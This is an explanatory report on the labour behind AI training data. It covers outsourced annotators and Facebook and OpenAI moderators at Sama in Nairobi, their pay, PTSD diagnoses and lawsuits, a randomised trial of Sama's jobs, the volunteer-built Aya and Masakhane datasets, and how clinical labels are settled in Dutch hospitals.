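Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that Amazon alone uses 18 data work suppliers, and that one supplier earns 48% of its profits from a single technology company. Such a supplier can hardly refuse a lower price or a shorter deadline, while its client can take the work to another firm. SOMO argues that workers bear the consequences when clients push prices down or end contracts abruptly.

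Dias reported that in Brazil, the outsourcing platform Appen hired people to fact-check posts and advertisements for Meta. They had to assess 40 posts an hour, about 90 seconds each, on subjects that included politics and devastating floods. The pay was $3.50 for each completed hour, and many workers didn't receive even that. Some workers asked ChatGPT for the answers.

Contracts can also end suddenly. In April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work there. Meta had controlled much of the working day, although Sama was the legal employer. One worker told Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that Meta's own software had tracked their productivity and bathroom breaks.

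The companies dispute all or part of this account. Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers, and Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025. Scale AI said its contributors choose when and how much they work.

Large technology companies usually don't disclose their suppliers, so outsiders mostly have to infer how a contract turns into an hourly target. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues could describe that step directly because managers told them how hourly targets were negotiated. The two kinds of evidence are consistent, but they come from different contracts.

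### Why requesters want strict instructions

Eva said that most labelling problems come from different interpretations, and seldom from laziness. If one annotator calls a scratch minor and another calls it severe, the model learns from contradictory examples. A strict rule prevents this even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Requesters also know what they are building, which annotators often don't. A machine-learning engineer at the Berlin company defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines."

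During a week-long unpaid "boot camp", Tasksource's trainers told new workers to think like a machine. They said that if a worker labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might treat it as one and crash into it, and that the crash would be the worker's fault.

Strict instructions also cost less, because every extra category and second opinion takes time. Several annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia said that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier, especially when deadlines were short.

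The consistency argument is convincing for scratches and SUVs, where any reasonable convention will do if everyone follows it. It is much weaker for ethnicity in snapshots, where a strict rule can make all the annotators wrong in the same way. Safety is a good reason to make labels precise, but also to listen to annotators. Someone labelling street scenes may well be the first to notice that the list has no label for a person lying in the road. Workers on Tasksource had no way to suggest a change, while Clickrating at least let workers leave comments.

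Strictness can also cost money, because requesters sometimes had to withdraw a task, correct the instructions and send it out again. All the practitioners Miceli and Posada interviewed said annotation companies cost more than platforms and deliver better data. They gave stable teams and direct contact with managers as the reasons. These are only eight people's opinions, but they suggest that buyers see some value in annotators who can ask questions.

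### Biased annotators or imposed labels?

Miceli and her co-authors argue that much of the bias in labels is imposed on annotators through the client's categories and the pressure to work cheaply and fast. Much of the research on biased labels focuses instead on annotators' own prejudices, which would call for selecting annotators more carefully, correcting for their leanings or leaving them less room to interpret. If Miceli and her co-authors are right, tighter control over annotators would only make them reproduce the client's bias more faithfully.

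The list in Sofia offered "Japanese" and "Korean", but an annotator still had to look at a face and judge which label to pick. Different people would probably pick differently, and their experience would influence the choice.

But personal bias can't explain why Gonzalo labelled "kick the latinos out" as harmless. He read it as hateful, and the scoring pushed him to choose the other label. Someone who saw only the finished dataset could wrongly blame a prejudiced annotator.

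To properly compare how much annotators and instructions each influence labels, a researcher would have different people label the same items under the same instructions, then have the same people label them under different instructions, and see which change altered the labels more. None of these field studies did this. Datasets such as DICES and PRISM, which record who gave each answer, allow the comparison between people.

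The field studies show that some bias enters before an annotator sees any data. The instruction documents are the best evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to talk. A few clear examples are enough to support this claim, such as a list of six US racial categories, which restricts every label made with it, whoever the annotator is.

This evidence can't show how much of the bias in a typical dataset comes from instructions. The researchers got the documents from the Argentine company, workers and internet searches, so nobody knows how typical the documents are. They found the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal contacts, and these workers were unusually dependent on the platforms. Workers with other ways to earn a living might argue more or leave.

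The two studies by Miceli and her co-authors also overlap, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. Both give the same wage and the same staff pseudonyms for the Argentine company, and one of Eva's remarks appears in both almost word for word. The Indian study is independent and also found that clients had more power, but it looked mainly at targets and scores and much less at what the categories meant.

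The annotators in Sofia are the hardest to interpret because they said the client's categories were obvious. If they meant it, their own views and the client's instructions would have led to the same labels, and interviews can't show which determined them. In Venezuela, workers often found the categories strange and used them anyway, so their labels followed the client's instructions rather than their own views.

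Some bad data reflects nobody's opinion. Teju skipped the film-or-game item because that was safer for her score. No client had asked for it to be removed, and she had no prejudice about it.

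## Sama in Nairobi: wages, psychological harm and the courts

Outsiders know an unusual amount about Sama, the outsourcing firm that announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi in 2026. A journalist obtained its payslips and the hourly rate one client paid, economists ran a randomised trial of its jobs, and former workers sued both Sama and Meta, the owner of Facebook.

Sama, which has its headquarters in California, began as a non-profit called Samasource and has since become a business. Like the offices in Buenos Aires and Sofia, it practises impact sourcing, and its executives' slogan is "give work, not aid". It recruits young people from Nairobi's low-income settlements, gives them a ten-day course in digital skills, and hires some of them to tag and annotate images for clients such as Google and Walmart. The company claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

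### Moderating Facebook

In 2019 Sama began moderating Facebook posts from sub-Saharan Africa. For *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, published in TIME, Perrigo (2022) interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and read payslips, contracts and emails. Nearly 200 moderators, who spoke at least 11 African languages between them, watched videos of murders, rapes, suicides and child abuse to decide what Facebook should take down.

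Several of them said they had accepted the job without knowing this. Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, thought he would be removing false information. Sama told him what the work involved only after he had moved to Kenya and been asked to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Two others had answered advertisements for call-centre agents.

The targets resembled those in the Indian annotation centres. A moderator had about 50 seconds for each item, or nearly 580 items in eight hours, and managers adjusted the target between 36 and 70 seconds depending on the workload. Moderators also had to decide correctly at least 84% of the time. If a quality analyst disagreed with a moderator, the analyst's answer stood and the moderator's score fell, even when both agreed that a post should be removed but gave different reasons.

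The scoring discouraged moderators from protecting themselves. Facebook's software could blur a video or show it in black and white, but one moderator never used these options because an unclear picture could lead to a wrong decision, which would count as an error. A former counsellor said managers repeatedly refused moderators' requests for "wellness breaks" because of the effect on productivity.

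Kenyan moderators took home about $1.46 an hour. Colleagues from abroad, who received a relocation bonus, took home about $2.20. In July 2019 Motaung organised more than 100 moderators, who petitioned for double pay and threatened to strike. Two executives flew in from San Francisco, and within weeks Sama fired Motaung for alleged bullying and for putting its relationship with Facebook at "great risk".

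Sama denied that any strike had taken place and said it had dismissed three employees for breaking workplace rules. Meta said it required contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support" and asked them to let moderators take as much time as they needed. Two weeks after the article, Sama raised moderators' pay by 30–50%, bringing the lowest take-home wage to about $2.20 an hour (Perrigo, 2022, *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*).

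### Toxic text for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. OpenAI wanted labelled examples to train a classifier that would recognise such text. It later built the classifier into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before users saw them. The work also helped OpenAI filter training data. About three dozen Sama employees worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

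Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on company documents and interviews with four of these workers. Sama disputed some of the figures:

| | Documents and workers | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama, per hour | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Junior annotators' take-home pay, per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 | $1.46 to $3.74 for all workers |
| Quality analysts' take-home pay, per hour | up to $2 | included in the range above |
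| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |

By Perrigo's figures, OpenAI paid between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama answered that the $12.50 an hour also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. That is a fair objection, since a client's price includes more than wages, and nobody has published Sama's profit on the project. But the annotators' pay was still a small part of the price. Paying each worker an extra dollar an hour, before tax, would have added about 8% to OpenAI's bill.

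The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. An annotator labelling 250 of them in a shift would have just over two minutes for each on average, compared with nearly eight minutes at 70 a shift.

OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. All four workers described the counselling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

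One annotator asked OpenAI whether to label a story as sexual violence if it began with a rape but the victim later seemed to take part willingly. The document in which she asked contains no reply. She had to read the passage closely to choose a label, and the classifier would learn from her choice.

The contracts ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that it cancelled all its work for OpenAI as a result. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images in those categories and had not opened them. Managers instead told staff that the work was cancelled because of TIME's article about Facebook.

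Most of the workers moved to other projects, losing a monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". In January 2023 Sama announced that it would also give up its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, eliminating about 200 jobs, and concentrate on annotating images and video.

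### Who has examined the moderators

The main clinical evidence comes from a lawsuit over those job losses. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 former moderators who volunteered from among about 185 claimants. According to medical reports that reached the court in December 2024, more than 140 had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and about four in five cases were severe.

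These are a psychiatrist's diagnoses, which are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers. Volunteering can't explain the result among the claimants, because even if everyone who didn't volunteer was healthy, about three quarters of the claimants had PTSD.

It is much harder to say what share of all moderators became ill, or how much of the illness the videos caused. People who were badly affected had more reason to sue, and the assessments supported their case. Nobody had examined them before they started the job, and there was no comparison group of similar people in other work. Some may have had earlier traumas, and by the time of the assessments they had also lost their jobs and spent more than a year in litigation.

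Other, weaker evidence also suggests psychological harm. Perrigo knew of at least two moderators who had resigned after doctors diagnosed conditions including PTSD, anxiety and depression, and of many more who could not afford a diagnosis. Moderators in Nairobi told Coda Story of insomnia and thoughts of suicide. One of the OpenAI annotators, who only read text, had recurring visions of a scene from one passage.

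GIZ reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about moderators and other workers who handle disturbing material across Africa and Asia. It added that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop these workers from reporting harm or seeking redress. GIZ based its report on existing research and on consultations with workers, organisers, researchers and journalists. These methods are good for identifying kinds of harm, but they can't measure how common it is.

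None of this gives a rate of illness for annotators in general. Someone who outlines cars or matches products may be bored, tired and badly paid without ever seeing anything traumatic. It is more useful to distinguish workers by what they have to look at, which job titles don't reliably show. The Kenyan annotator who told AFP about outlining the wounds of dead people was labelling images, and the OpenAI teams were officially doing data annotation too.

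### What the Kenyan courts have decided

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. According to TIME, he alleged forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting in breach of the Kenyan constitution. A second case followed in March 2023, as Sama was closing its moderation office. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, count 43 moderators at the start of this case, and about 185 eventually joined.

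The moderators said that Sama had dismissed them for trying to organise a union and that Meta had then told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. The labour court suspended the redundancies while it considered the case. When Sama left some of the moderators out of its April payroll, the court ordered it to pay them (Njanja, 2023, *Meta content review partner Sama told by court to pay moderator*).

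Meta's defence in both cases was that it had no base in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. A third case, about hate speech during the war in Ethiopia, raised a related question. One of the claimants is Abrham Meareg, whose father, a chemistry professor, was murdered after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links with a rebel party. The main rulings so far concern who can be sued and where:

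| Ruling | Legal question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labour court, February 2023, Motaung's case | Can a moderator sue Meta in Kenya, although it isn't based there? | Yes |
| Labour court, April 2023, dismissals case | Can the labour court hear a dismissal claim against Meta as well as its contractors? | Yes |
| Labour court, 2023, dismissals case | Does a contract with Sama mean that Meta was not the employer? | No, Meta was the "true employer" |
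| Court of Appeal, September 2024, both cases | Was the labour court right about its jurisdiction? | Yes |
| High Court, 2025, Ethiopia case | Can Kenyan courts hear a claim about posts that did harm in Ethiopia? | Yes |

The "true employer" finding could matter beyond moderation. According to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, the judge relied partly on the fact that moderators worked in Facebook's own software. Many annotators also work in a client's software, so they might be able to make the same argument. But the judge made this finding before a full trial, and a later court may not accept it.

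The court had jurisdiction in the Ethiopian case because the moderators' office was in Nairobi. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that Facebook was still reviewing content there when the claimants filed their petition in December 2022. Sama stopped this work three months later.

No court has yet decided whether the dismissals were unlawful or whether Meta and Sama must pay for the moderators' illnesses. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, according to the Eastleigh Voice, a Nairobi news site. After losing on appeal, Meta said it would go to the Supreme Court and asked the labour court to suspend the case. The judge refused, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*.

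The size of the claim is also unclear. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives $1.6 billion, while Mwananchi gives 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million.

The dispute was still growing in late 2026. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on whether the claimants in the Ethiopian case could add new evidence.

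Outside the courts, more than 150 moderators formed a union in 2023, and Kenyan annotators now have a Data Labelers Association. The government has given them less support. Gathimba argues that it wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side.

### The case for Sama's wages

Sama's founder, Leila Janah, told the BBC in 2018 that it was critical to "not pay wages that would distort local labor markets". Most jobs in Kenya are informal and insecure, so the realistic alternative for a young applicant in Nairobi is casual work or none. A company that doubled its wages might lose its clients to a cheaper country, leaving its workers without jobs. On this view, people who want to help should ask for more such jobs and be careful about campaigns that drive clients away.

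In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021), David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kiara Wahnschafft, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked in partnership with Sama to follow 1,115 applicants to its training course. The applicants were between 18 and 35, had finished secondary school and spoke English, and about 60% were unemployed.

The researchers assigned the applicants at random to three groups. The 281 people in the control group got nothing from Sama. Another 286 took the course but could not apply for a job at Sama, and 548 took the course and received a referral for one. Because of the random assignment, later differences between the groups should come from the programme and not from the kind of person who applies. The researchers estimated those differences with a regression:

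outcome = a × (training only) + b × (training and referral) + c × (outcome at the start) + adjustments for the months of enrolment and survey

Here a and b are the average differences from the control group. The final survey, about two and a half years after enrolment, gave these results:

| | Control group | Training only | Training and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, in shillings | 13,440 | +2,033 | +4,973 |
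| Unemployment | 30% | −1 point | −10 points |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 | +6.0 |

The differences for training alone are too small to distinguish from chance. Those for training with a referral are statistically significant, and earnings rose by 37%. Among women, earnings were 60% higher than in the control group, compared with 26% among men. People with referrals also had more savings and rated their lives half a step higher on a ten-step scale.

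These averages include everyone with a referral, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those Sama hired was probably larger. People who had worked there and left also earned more than the control group, which suggests that the experience helped them elsewhere. This comparison is less reliable, because neither being hired nor leaving was random.

The trial has the usual flaws of a long survey, but they don't undermine the main result. Many people with referrals were too busy to answer the survey at 16 months, but they responded to the final survey as often as the control group. Some of the final interviews took place after Kenya's first Covid restrictions, when Sama's employees could work from home, but excluding those interviews barely changes the effect on earnings. The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that Sama's annotation jobs left people poorer.

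### Better than the alternative

Much of the gain in earnings came from working more hours. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by the research network that promotes such trials, reports a 22% rise in hours. With earnings up 37%, that works out to about 12% more per hour. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that Sama's main benefit was steady, full-time work. Such work matters a lot to someone with no job, but the calculation is little evidence of whether the hourly wage was high.

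Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so Sama's pay could be generous or ordinary depending on which minimum it is compared with. Atkin and colleagues give an average of $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times the minimum wage they use. Over 22 nine-hour shifts, that is $1.52 an hour, the same as the minimum Perrigo gives for a receptionist in Nairobi during the OpenAI project.

The trial also covered different work: tagging and annotating images, classifying data and building datasets for machine learning. It began in 2017, before Sama moderated for Facebook, and its last surveys came before the OpenAI contracts. The researchers asked about life satisfaction but did not report on symptoms of trauma. If anything, the trial is evidence that ordinary annotation in a stable office can be good for people, which is another reason not to apply the moderators' diagnoses to every annotator.

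A bargain can leave both sides better off and still be unfair. The control group's average earnings were so low that almost any full-time formal job would have looked good by comparison, including a job with dangerous conditions or a very unequal division of the client's money. The trial therefore can't distinguish a fair employer from an unfair one that pays slightly more than casual work.

The local-wage argument is weakest for moderation. People who thought they were joining a call centre had not agreed to the risk, and a low local wage doesn't make PTSD less serious. Facebook paid $52 million in 2020 to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States over the same kind of harm. Sama's pay rise in 2022 also suggests that it could have paid more under the contract earlier, although it stopped doing moderation less than a year later, so the higher wage may not have lasted.

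Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford that assessed Sama in 2023, judges companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. The trial deals mainly with pay, while Motaung's complaint was largely about the other standards. An employer can pay well above the local rate and still break the law by firing someone for starting a union.

Whatever the wage, workers benefit only as long as the client stays. Sama still depended on Meta after it withdrew from moderation, and in 2026 it made 1,108 workers redundant, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), after losing another Meta contract. The trial gives some reason to hope that their experience will help them find other work. But the people it followed had left a company that was still hiring, and these 1,108 began looking for jobs in the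 same city at the same time.

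## Aya and Masakhane: datasets built by named volunteers

Some people build datasets without pay because they want computers to work in their own language. Aya is a collection of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote and corrected it in 2023 for a project led by the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models. Masakhane is a network of researchers and speakers that began in 2019 and builds translation systems for African languages. Unlike Sama, which asked Daniel Motaung to sign a non-disclosure agreement, both projects published contributors' names, though far from all of them.

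### How Aya found its volunteers

Cohere For AI's call for volunteers, *about aya* (2023), invited "everyday citizens, teachers, linguists and lifelong learners" who were fluent in a language other than English. They didn't need to know anything about AI.

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project recruited volunteers. Six volunteer regional leads chose 84 native speakers as "language ambassadors", who looked for others through social media and the chat service Discord. At first people could sign in only with a Discord account, but few people use Discord in some countries. When the organisers added Google accounts, registrations jumped in several new places.

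The ambassador for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, recalls in *An inspiring open science journey to remember* (2024) filling in a form that seemed to require only knowing the language. The ambassador had just finished a degree, missed volunteering and thought a weekly meeting would fit into free time. The first job was correcting the machine-translated Sinhala that filled the platform and mostly made no sense. By the end of September the group was falling behind, so it set a target of 5,000 corrected pairs and 4,000 new ones, and passed it within three months.

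### What the volunteers wrote and corrected

Developers teach a language model to follow instructions by training it on prompts paired with good answers. Aya's volunteers wrote new pairs, edited existing ones and rated each other's edits. A Malay speaker explained what nasi lemak is. A Persian speaker asked how many nests the pigeon tower at Meybod has (four thousand). The Telugu ambassador made sure the data included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poem, as the group could find.

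A leaderboard ranked the volunteers. Halfway through, the organisers changed the ranking to reward quality as well as quantity:

score = (average rating of edits − 3) × number of edits + (share of new pairs approved) × number of new pairs

Other volunteers rated each edit from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no noticeable difference. Each edit earned the contributor's average rating minus 3, or nothing if that average fell below 3, and each approved new pair earned one point. Someone with 200 edits rated 4.2 on average and 100 new pairs, 80% of them approved, would score 1.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 320. An edit could earn up to two points and a new pair only one, so the formula favoured people who corrected others' work.

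Answers became longer after the change, partly because the guidelines told people to expand short answers into sentences or paragraphs. Volunteers tended to approve of longer pairs, but the correlation was only 0.27.

The volunteers had much more say in their work than the annotators in Sofia, who had to assign every face to one of a client's seven ethnic categories. The volunteers chose their own subjects and argued with the coordinators over what counted as a separate language. Wolof wasn't on the original list of 101 languages but was added because its speakers contributed so much. The organisers still decided what made a good answer, but volunteers who disagreed risked only a lower place on the leaderboard.

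### One person's Zulu

By the end, 2,997 people in 119 countries had registered, speaking 134 languages and dialects between them. The dataset's summary card gives 2,007 contributors from 110 countries, so about a third of those who registered apparently added nothing to the final file.

The contributors produced 204,114 pairs, or about 102 each, but the work was spread very unevenly across languages. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the pairs, and Zulu and Sindhi each had only one annotator.

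This also weakens the quality control, which relied on speakers of a language checking each other's work. Singh and colleagues found one volunteer who had submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic, none of which quite followed the format. The volunteer had pasted the start of a text as the prompt, instead of a question, and the rest as the answer. In a language with few other contributors, items like these can make up a large part of the data.

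### Who became an author of the Aya paper

The paper on the dataset has 33 authors, fewer than 2% of the contributors. Ten of them worked for Cohere or its lab. Another 14, including the first three listed, gave the lab's volunteer community as their only affiliation, so people who listed no university or company did get prominent credit. But nearly 2,000 contributors are not listed as authors, so writing pairs can't have been enough for authorship.

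Other volunteers received smaller rewards. Those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions got certificates and Aya clothing, and the organisers named the most active volunteers in the dataset's documentation. The Sinhala group had its contributors' names put on a one-inch chip as a memento.

### Masakhane's choice of languages

Masakhane began at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, and within about a year had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) places crowdsourcing at the bottom of a scale of participation, because the crowd only supplies data. Masakhane aimed for the top of the scale, where participants also help to define the problem and interpret the results.

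Masakhane members voted on meeting agendas. For the 2020 paper, 33 members each chose language pairs they cared about and trained translation models for them. Beginners had tutorials and free online computing. The results covered more than 30 African languages, many with almost no digital text.

Participants also chose what to translate. A group of Nigerians translated their own writings into Yoruba and Igbo, including religious stories and undergraduate theses. A Namibian held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped the network obtain public parliamentary texts that were hard to access.

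Most of the training text nevertheless came from JW300, a collection of translations made for missionary work. To test the models on other subjects, 11 volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in ten days, often with help from family or friends. Nekoto and colleagues compared the models' output with the corrected versions using BLEU, a standard measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 100.

The model for Dendi, a West African language, scored 22 on the missionary text but only 0.3 on a Covid-19 survey, where the volunteer correcting its translations replaced practically everything. Igbo fell from 35 to 12, partly because the training data mixed dialects and the evaluator had to settle on one. Yoruba rose from 39 to 86, but the survey had only 39 sentences and usually one evaluator per language, so the Yoruba score may reflect a lenient corrector as much as a good model. The Dendi result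 is hard to dismiss, and an automatic score on the missionary text would not have revealed it.

### An author called "for all"

The first author of Masakhane's 2020 paper is ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", which stands for the whole community. Nearly 50 named people follow, with affiliations that include the South African parliament, Translators without Borders and a Nigerian college of dental technology. In an earlier workshop paper, *Masakhane* (2020), the members had listed their names in random order "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order".

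At least some citations of Masakhane's paper keep the symbol. Aya's organisers cite the paper as the work of "∀ et al."

About one in eight Masakhane participants became authors, a larger share than in Aya. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Aya, because many of Masakhane's participants trained or evaluated a model, while some of Aya's wrote only a pair or two. More than ten Masakhane participants also published their own workshop papers on particular languages. For a student without a research job, such a paper may be more useful than a place in a long author list.

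### Why credit for data is scarce

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). The interviewees worked in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as cancer detection and loans. The researchers described "data cascades", in which an early fault in the data compounds and causes failures much later. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* compares the result to a debt that builds up over time.

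The volunteer's 3,684 misformatted items could have started a cascade. If nobody had noticed them, a model might have learned to continue Somali texts when users wanted answers, and its developers might have spent weeks adjusting the model before checking the data.

Sambasivan and colleagues blame the low status of data work, which they call the most "under-valued and de-glamorised" part of AI. People who want a reputation therefore have good reason to work on models rather than data.

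These interviews predate ChatGPT, and companies have since spent heavily on data, so they are best read as history. There is little evidence on whether the status of the work has also risen. Cohere Labs' *community research*, a page by Aya's organisers under the lab's newer name, celebrates Aya dataset authors alongside people who published on models. This is a small sign that a dataset can now count as a research achievement, at least for those who become authors.

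### Workshops on reports of murdered women

A more recent project paid its participants and let them change the labels. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) worked with 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries who labelled news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The labels marked good reporting, such as explaining the wider problem, and bad reporting, such as blaming the victim.

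The organisers drafted the list of labels from existing guidelines and treated it as a starting point. Participants made several changes:

- They asked for a label for passive sentences that hide the killer's responsibility, which are common in Spanish-language news.
- They extended the task to photographs, because a picture can change how readers understand the text.
- They refined the label for "othering", after pointing out that a detail such as "machete blows" can mark people as poor or backward in the Caribbean.

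Participants also found faults that the organisers had missed. In one group, they pointed out six problems in an example article that a facilitator had already labelled.

The first workshop used English, Spanish and Portuguese together, and translating the labels caused problems. "Passionate outburst", an example of sensational language, became "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse such murders. People also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact place of a crime. The organisers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, agreed on a working list. The English speakers, who came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to agree.

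All this ran from December 2024 to October 2025. At the end, 28 people labelled about 15 articles each on their own, producing roughly 430 sets of labels. Gao and colleagues say a small team could have written the labels itself, sent the job to a platform and finished in a week. They had not yet decided whether they could manage a Portuguese workshop.

The better labels could well be worth the months of work where a wrong category does real harm, but the method would be a poor choice where mistakes matter little. The study doesn't test whether the labels are worth the time, since nobody trained a model on the old and new labels to compare them.

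### Credit instead of wages

| Project | People who took part | Authors of the paper | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 2,007 contributors | 33 | None for volunteers |
| Masakhane, 2020 | more than 400 | nearly 50 | None for evaluators |
| Feminicide workshops | 79 | 6 | $60 to $100 for the later workshops, $40 to $190 for labelling alone |

Critics can fairly object that Aya gave volunteers credit instead of wages while a company used their work. *Aya Model* (2024) describes training Cohere's own model on that work, including prompt templates the volunteers had written in their native languages. Cohere For AI later released Aya 23, and in July 2026 Cohere was still promoting a model called Tiny Aya.

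To get reliable test prompts in six languages, Cohere paid its regular annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct machine translations. Volunteers on the same project had been doing very similar work for free. If each pair took five minutes, which is only a guess, the volunteers' 204,114 pairs took about 17,000 hours, worth about 510,000 Canadian dollars at that rate.

The organisers reply that contributors were not motivated by money. Singh and colleagues write that the volunteers acted out of "community, identity, and social justice". The Malagasy ambassador, for example, planned to use the data to build speech apps for people who can't read. Cohere For AI had promised from the start to release the models, data and annotation tool openly, and anyone may use the dataset, including commercially.

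This is a good answer to the charge that Cohere took the data for itself. It is less convincing on who benefits most, because training a model also takes expensive computers. The Aya paper points out that speakers of neglected languages often lack both data and computing power, and Aya gave them mainly the data. The objection applies less to Masakhane, since its participants set the goals and no single company led it, but companies can use its public data too.

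Authorship, which some clinicians also receive for annotating hospital data, is worth most to people building a research career. It provides no income, and a Venezuelan who depends on about $20 a week from a platform can hardly spend evenings writing prompts in exchange for a certificate.

Asia supplied 59% of Aya's contributions and Africa 27%, so volunteering isn't limited to rich countries. More than two thirds of the registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men, which suggests that free time and family duties may affect who volunteers as much as nationality does. War and poor infrastructure also limited participation. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped when fighting spread in Myanmar, and power cuts ended some online meetings early.

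Gao and colleagues paid people partly because they worried that relying on goodwill would determine who could take part and add to the unpaid work that many women in activism already do. Even so, they did not pay participants for the first workshop, some later payments arrived late, and the researchers had to advance money themselves because their universities had no easy way to pay people in so many countries.

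## Two Dutch teaching hospitals: how a clinical label is settled

An annotator in Buenos Aires who was unsure about a label could pass the question up to the client. In a hospital, the person to ask is usually a radiologist or cardiologist, who may not know the answer either.

Luitse and Blanke (2026), in *Zones of (un)certainty*, describe how annotators settle on a clinical label. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 12 annotators at two Dutch university medical centres and had them label data while explaining aloud what they were looking at. They also drew on MIDL's online workshop *Medical Data Annotation Practices* (2025), which Luitse co-organised, but their examples come from the interviews.

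All 12 annotators were doctoral researchers, seven in AI and five working as junior doctors in intensive care. The AI researchers labelled scans for their own projects, partly because few specialists had time. Luitse and Blanke found the participants through professional contacts, so the interviews show how annotators make labelling decisions but not how common each practice is.

The study sorts these decisions into three overlapping "zones of (un)certainty", situations in which annotators turn doubt into a label. In one, they look at the data from more angles until they feel sure enough. In another, their judgement drifts as they repeat the work and talk to other people. In the last, they set a threshold that forces a range of possibilities into a single label.

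### Calcium and a bypass

One AI researcher marked calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans. Each scan was a stack of flat images, each showing a slice 3 millimetres thick. The calcium could look suddenly different from one slice to the next, and calcium that seemed to lie inside an organ in one scan could seem to lie outside it in another, because the patient was in a different position.

The researcher scrolled up and down the stack, then searched an older dataset, labelled by several experts, for a patient with calcium in the same place. This didn't always work, but it helped with rare cases. Some of the doubt came from an old scanner that had moved the patient between slices, causing jumps that made it look as if slices were missing.

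Another AI researcher marked the points where arteries divide. Some patients had a bypass around a blocked artery that lay almost exactly where the original ran. The researcher struggled to decide whether to call the bypass the artery, since it looked similar enough but was "in a slightly different place".

After switching between views and connecting pixels of similar brightness, the researcher settled on a rule. A vessel that hadn't visibly shifted counted as the original, even if its brightness differed, and one that had shifted counted as a new branch. A model trained on these labels may learn to treat some bypasses as natural arteries. This could be harmless if the model only has to find where arteries divide, but it would mislead anyone who reused the data to study blocked arteries.

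### Three colleagues, three opinions

Annotators also changed their minds. While outlining knee implants, one researcher realised that they didn't fully know what an implant looked like, and showed screenshots to clinicians, who pointed out parts that didn't belong to it. The researcher gradually developed a personal protocol from these conversations. Unless the researcher went back and revised the earlier outlines, those outlines reflect a different idea of an implant from the later ones.

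Others said they might label the same image differently two days later, or that they got into a rhythm and used the wrong label without noticing. A second annotator would catch some of these mistakes, but many of the AI researchers worked largely alone.

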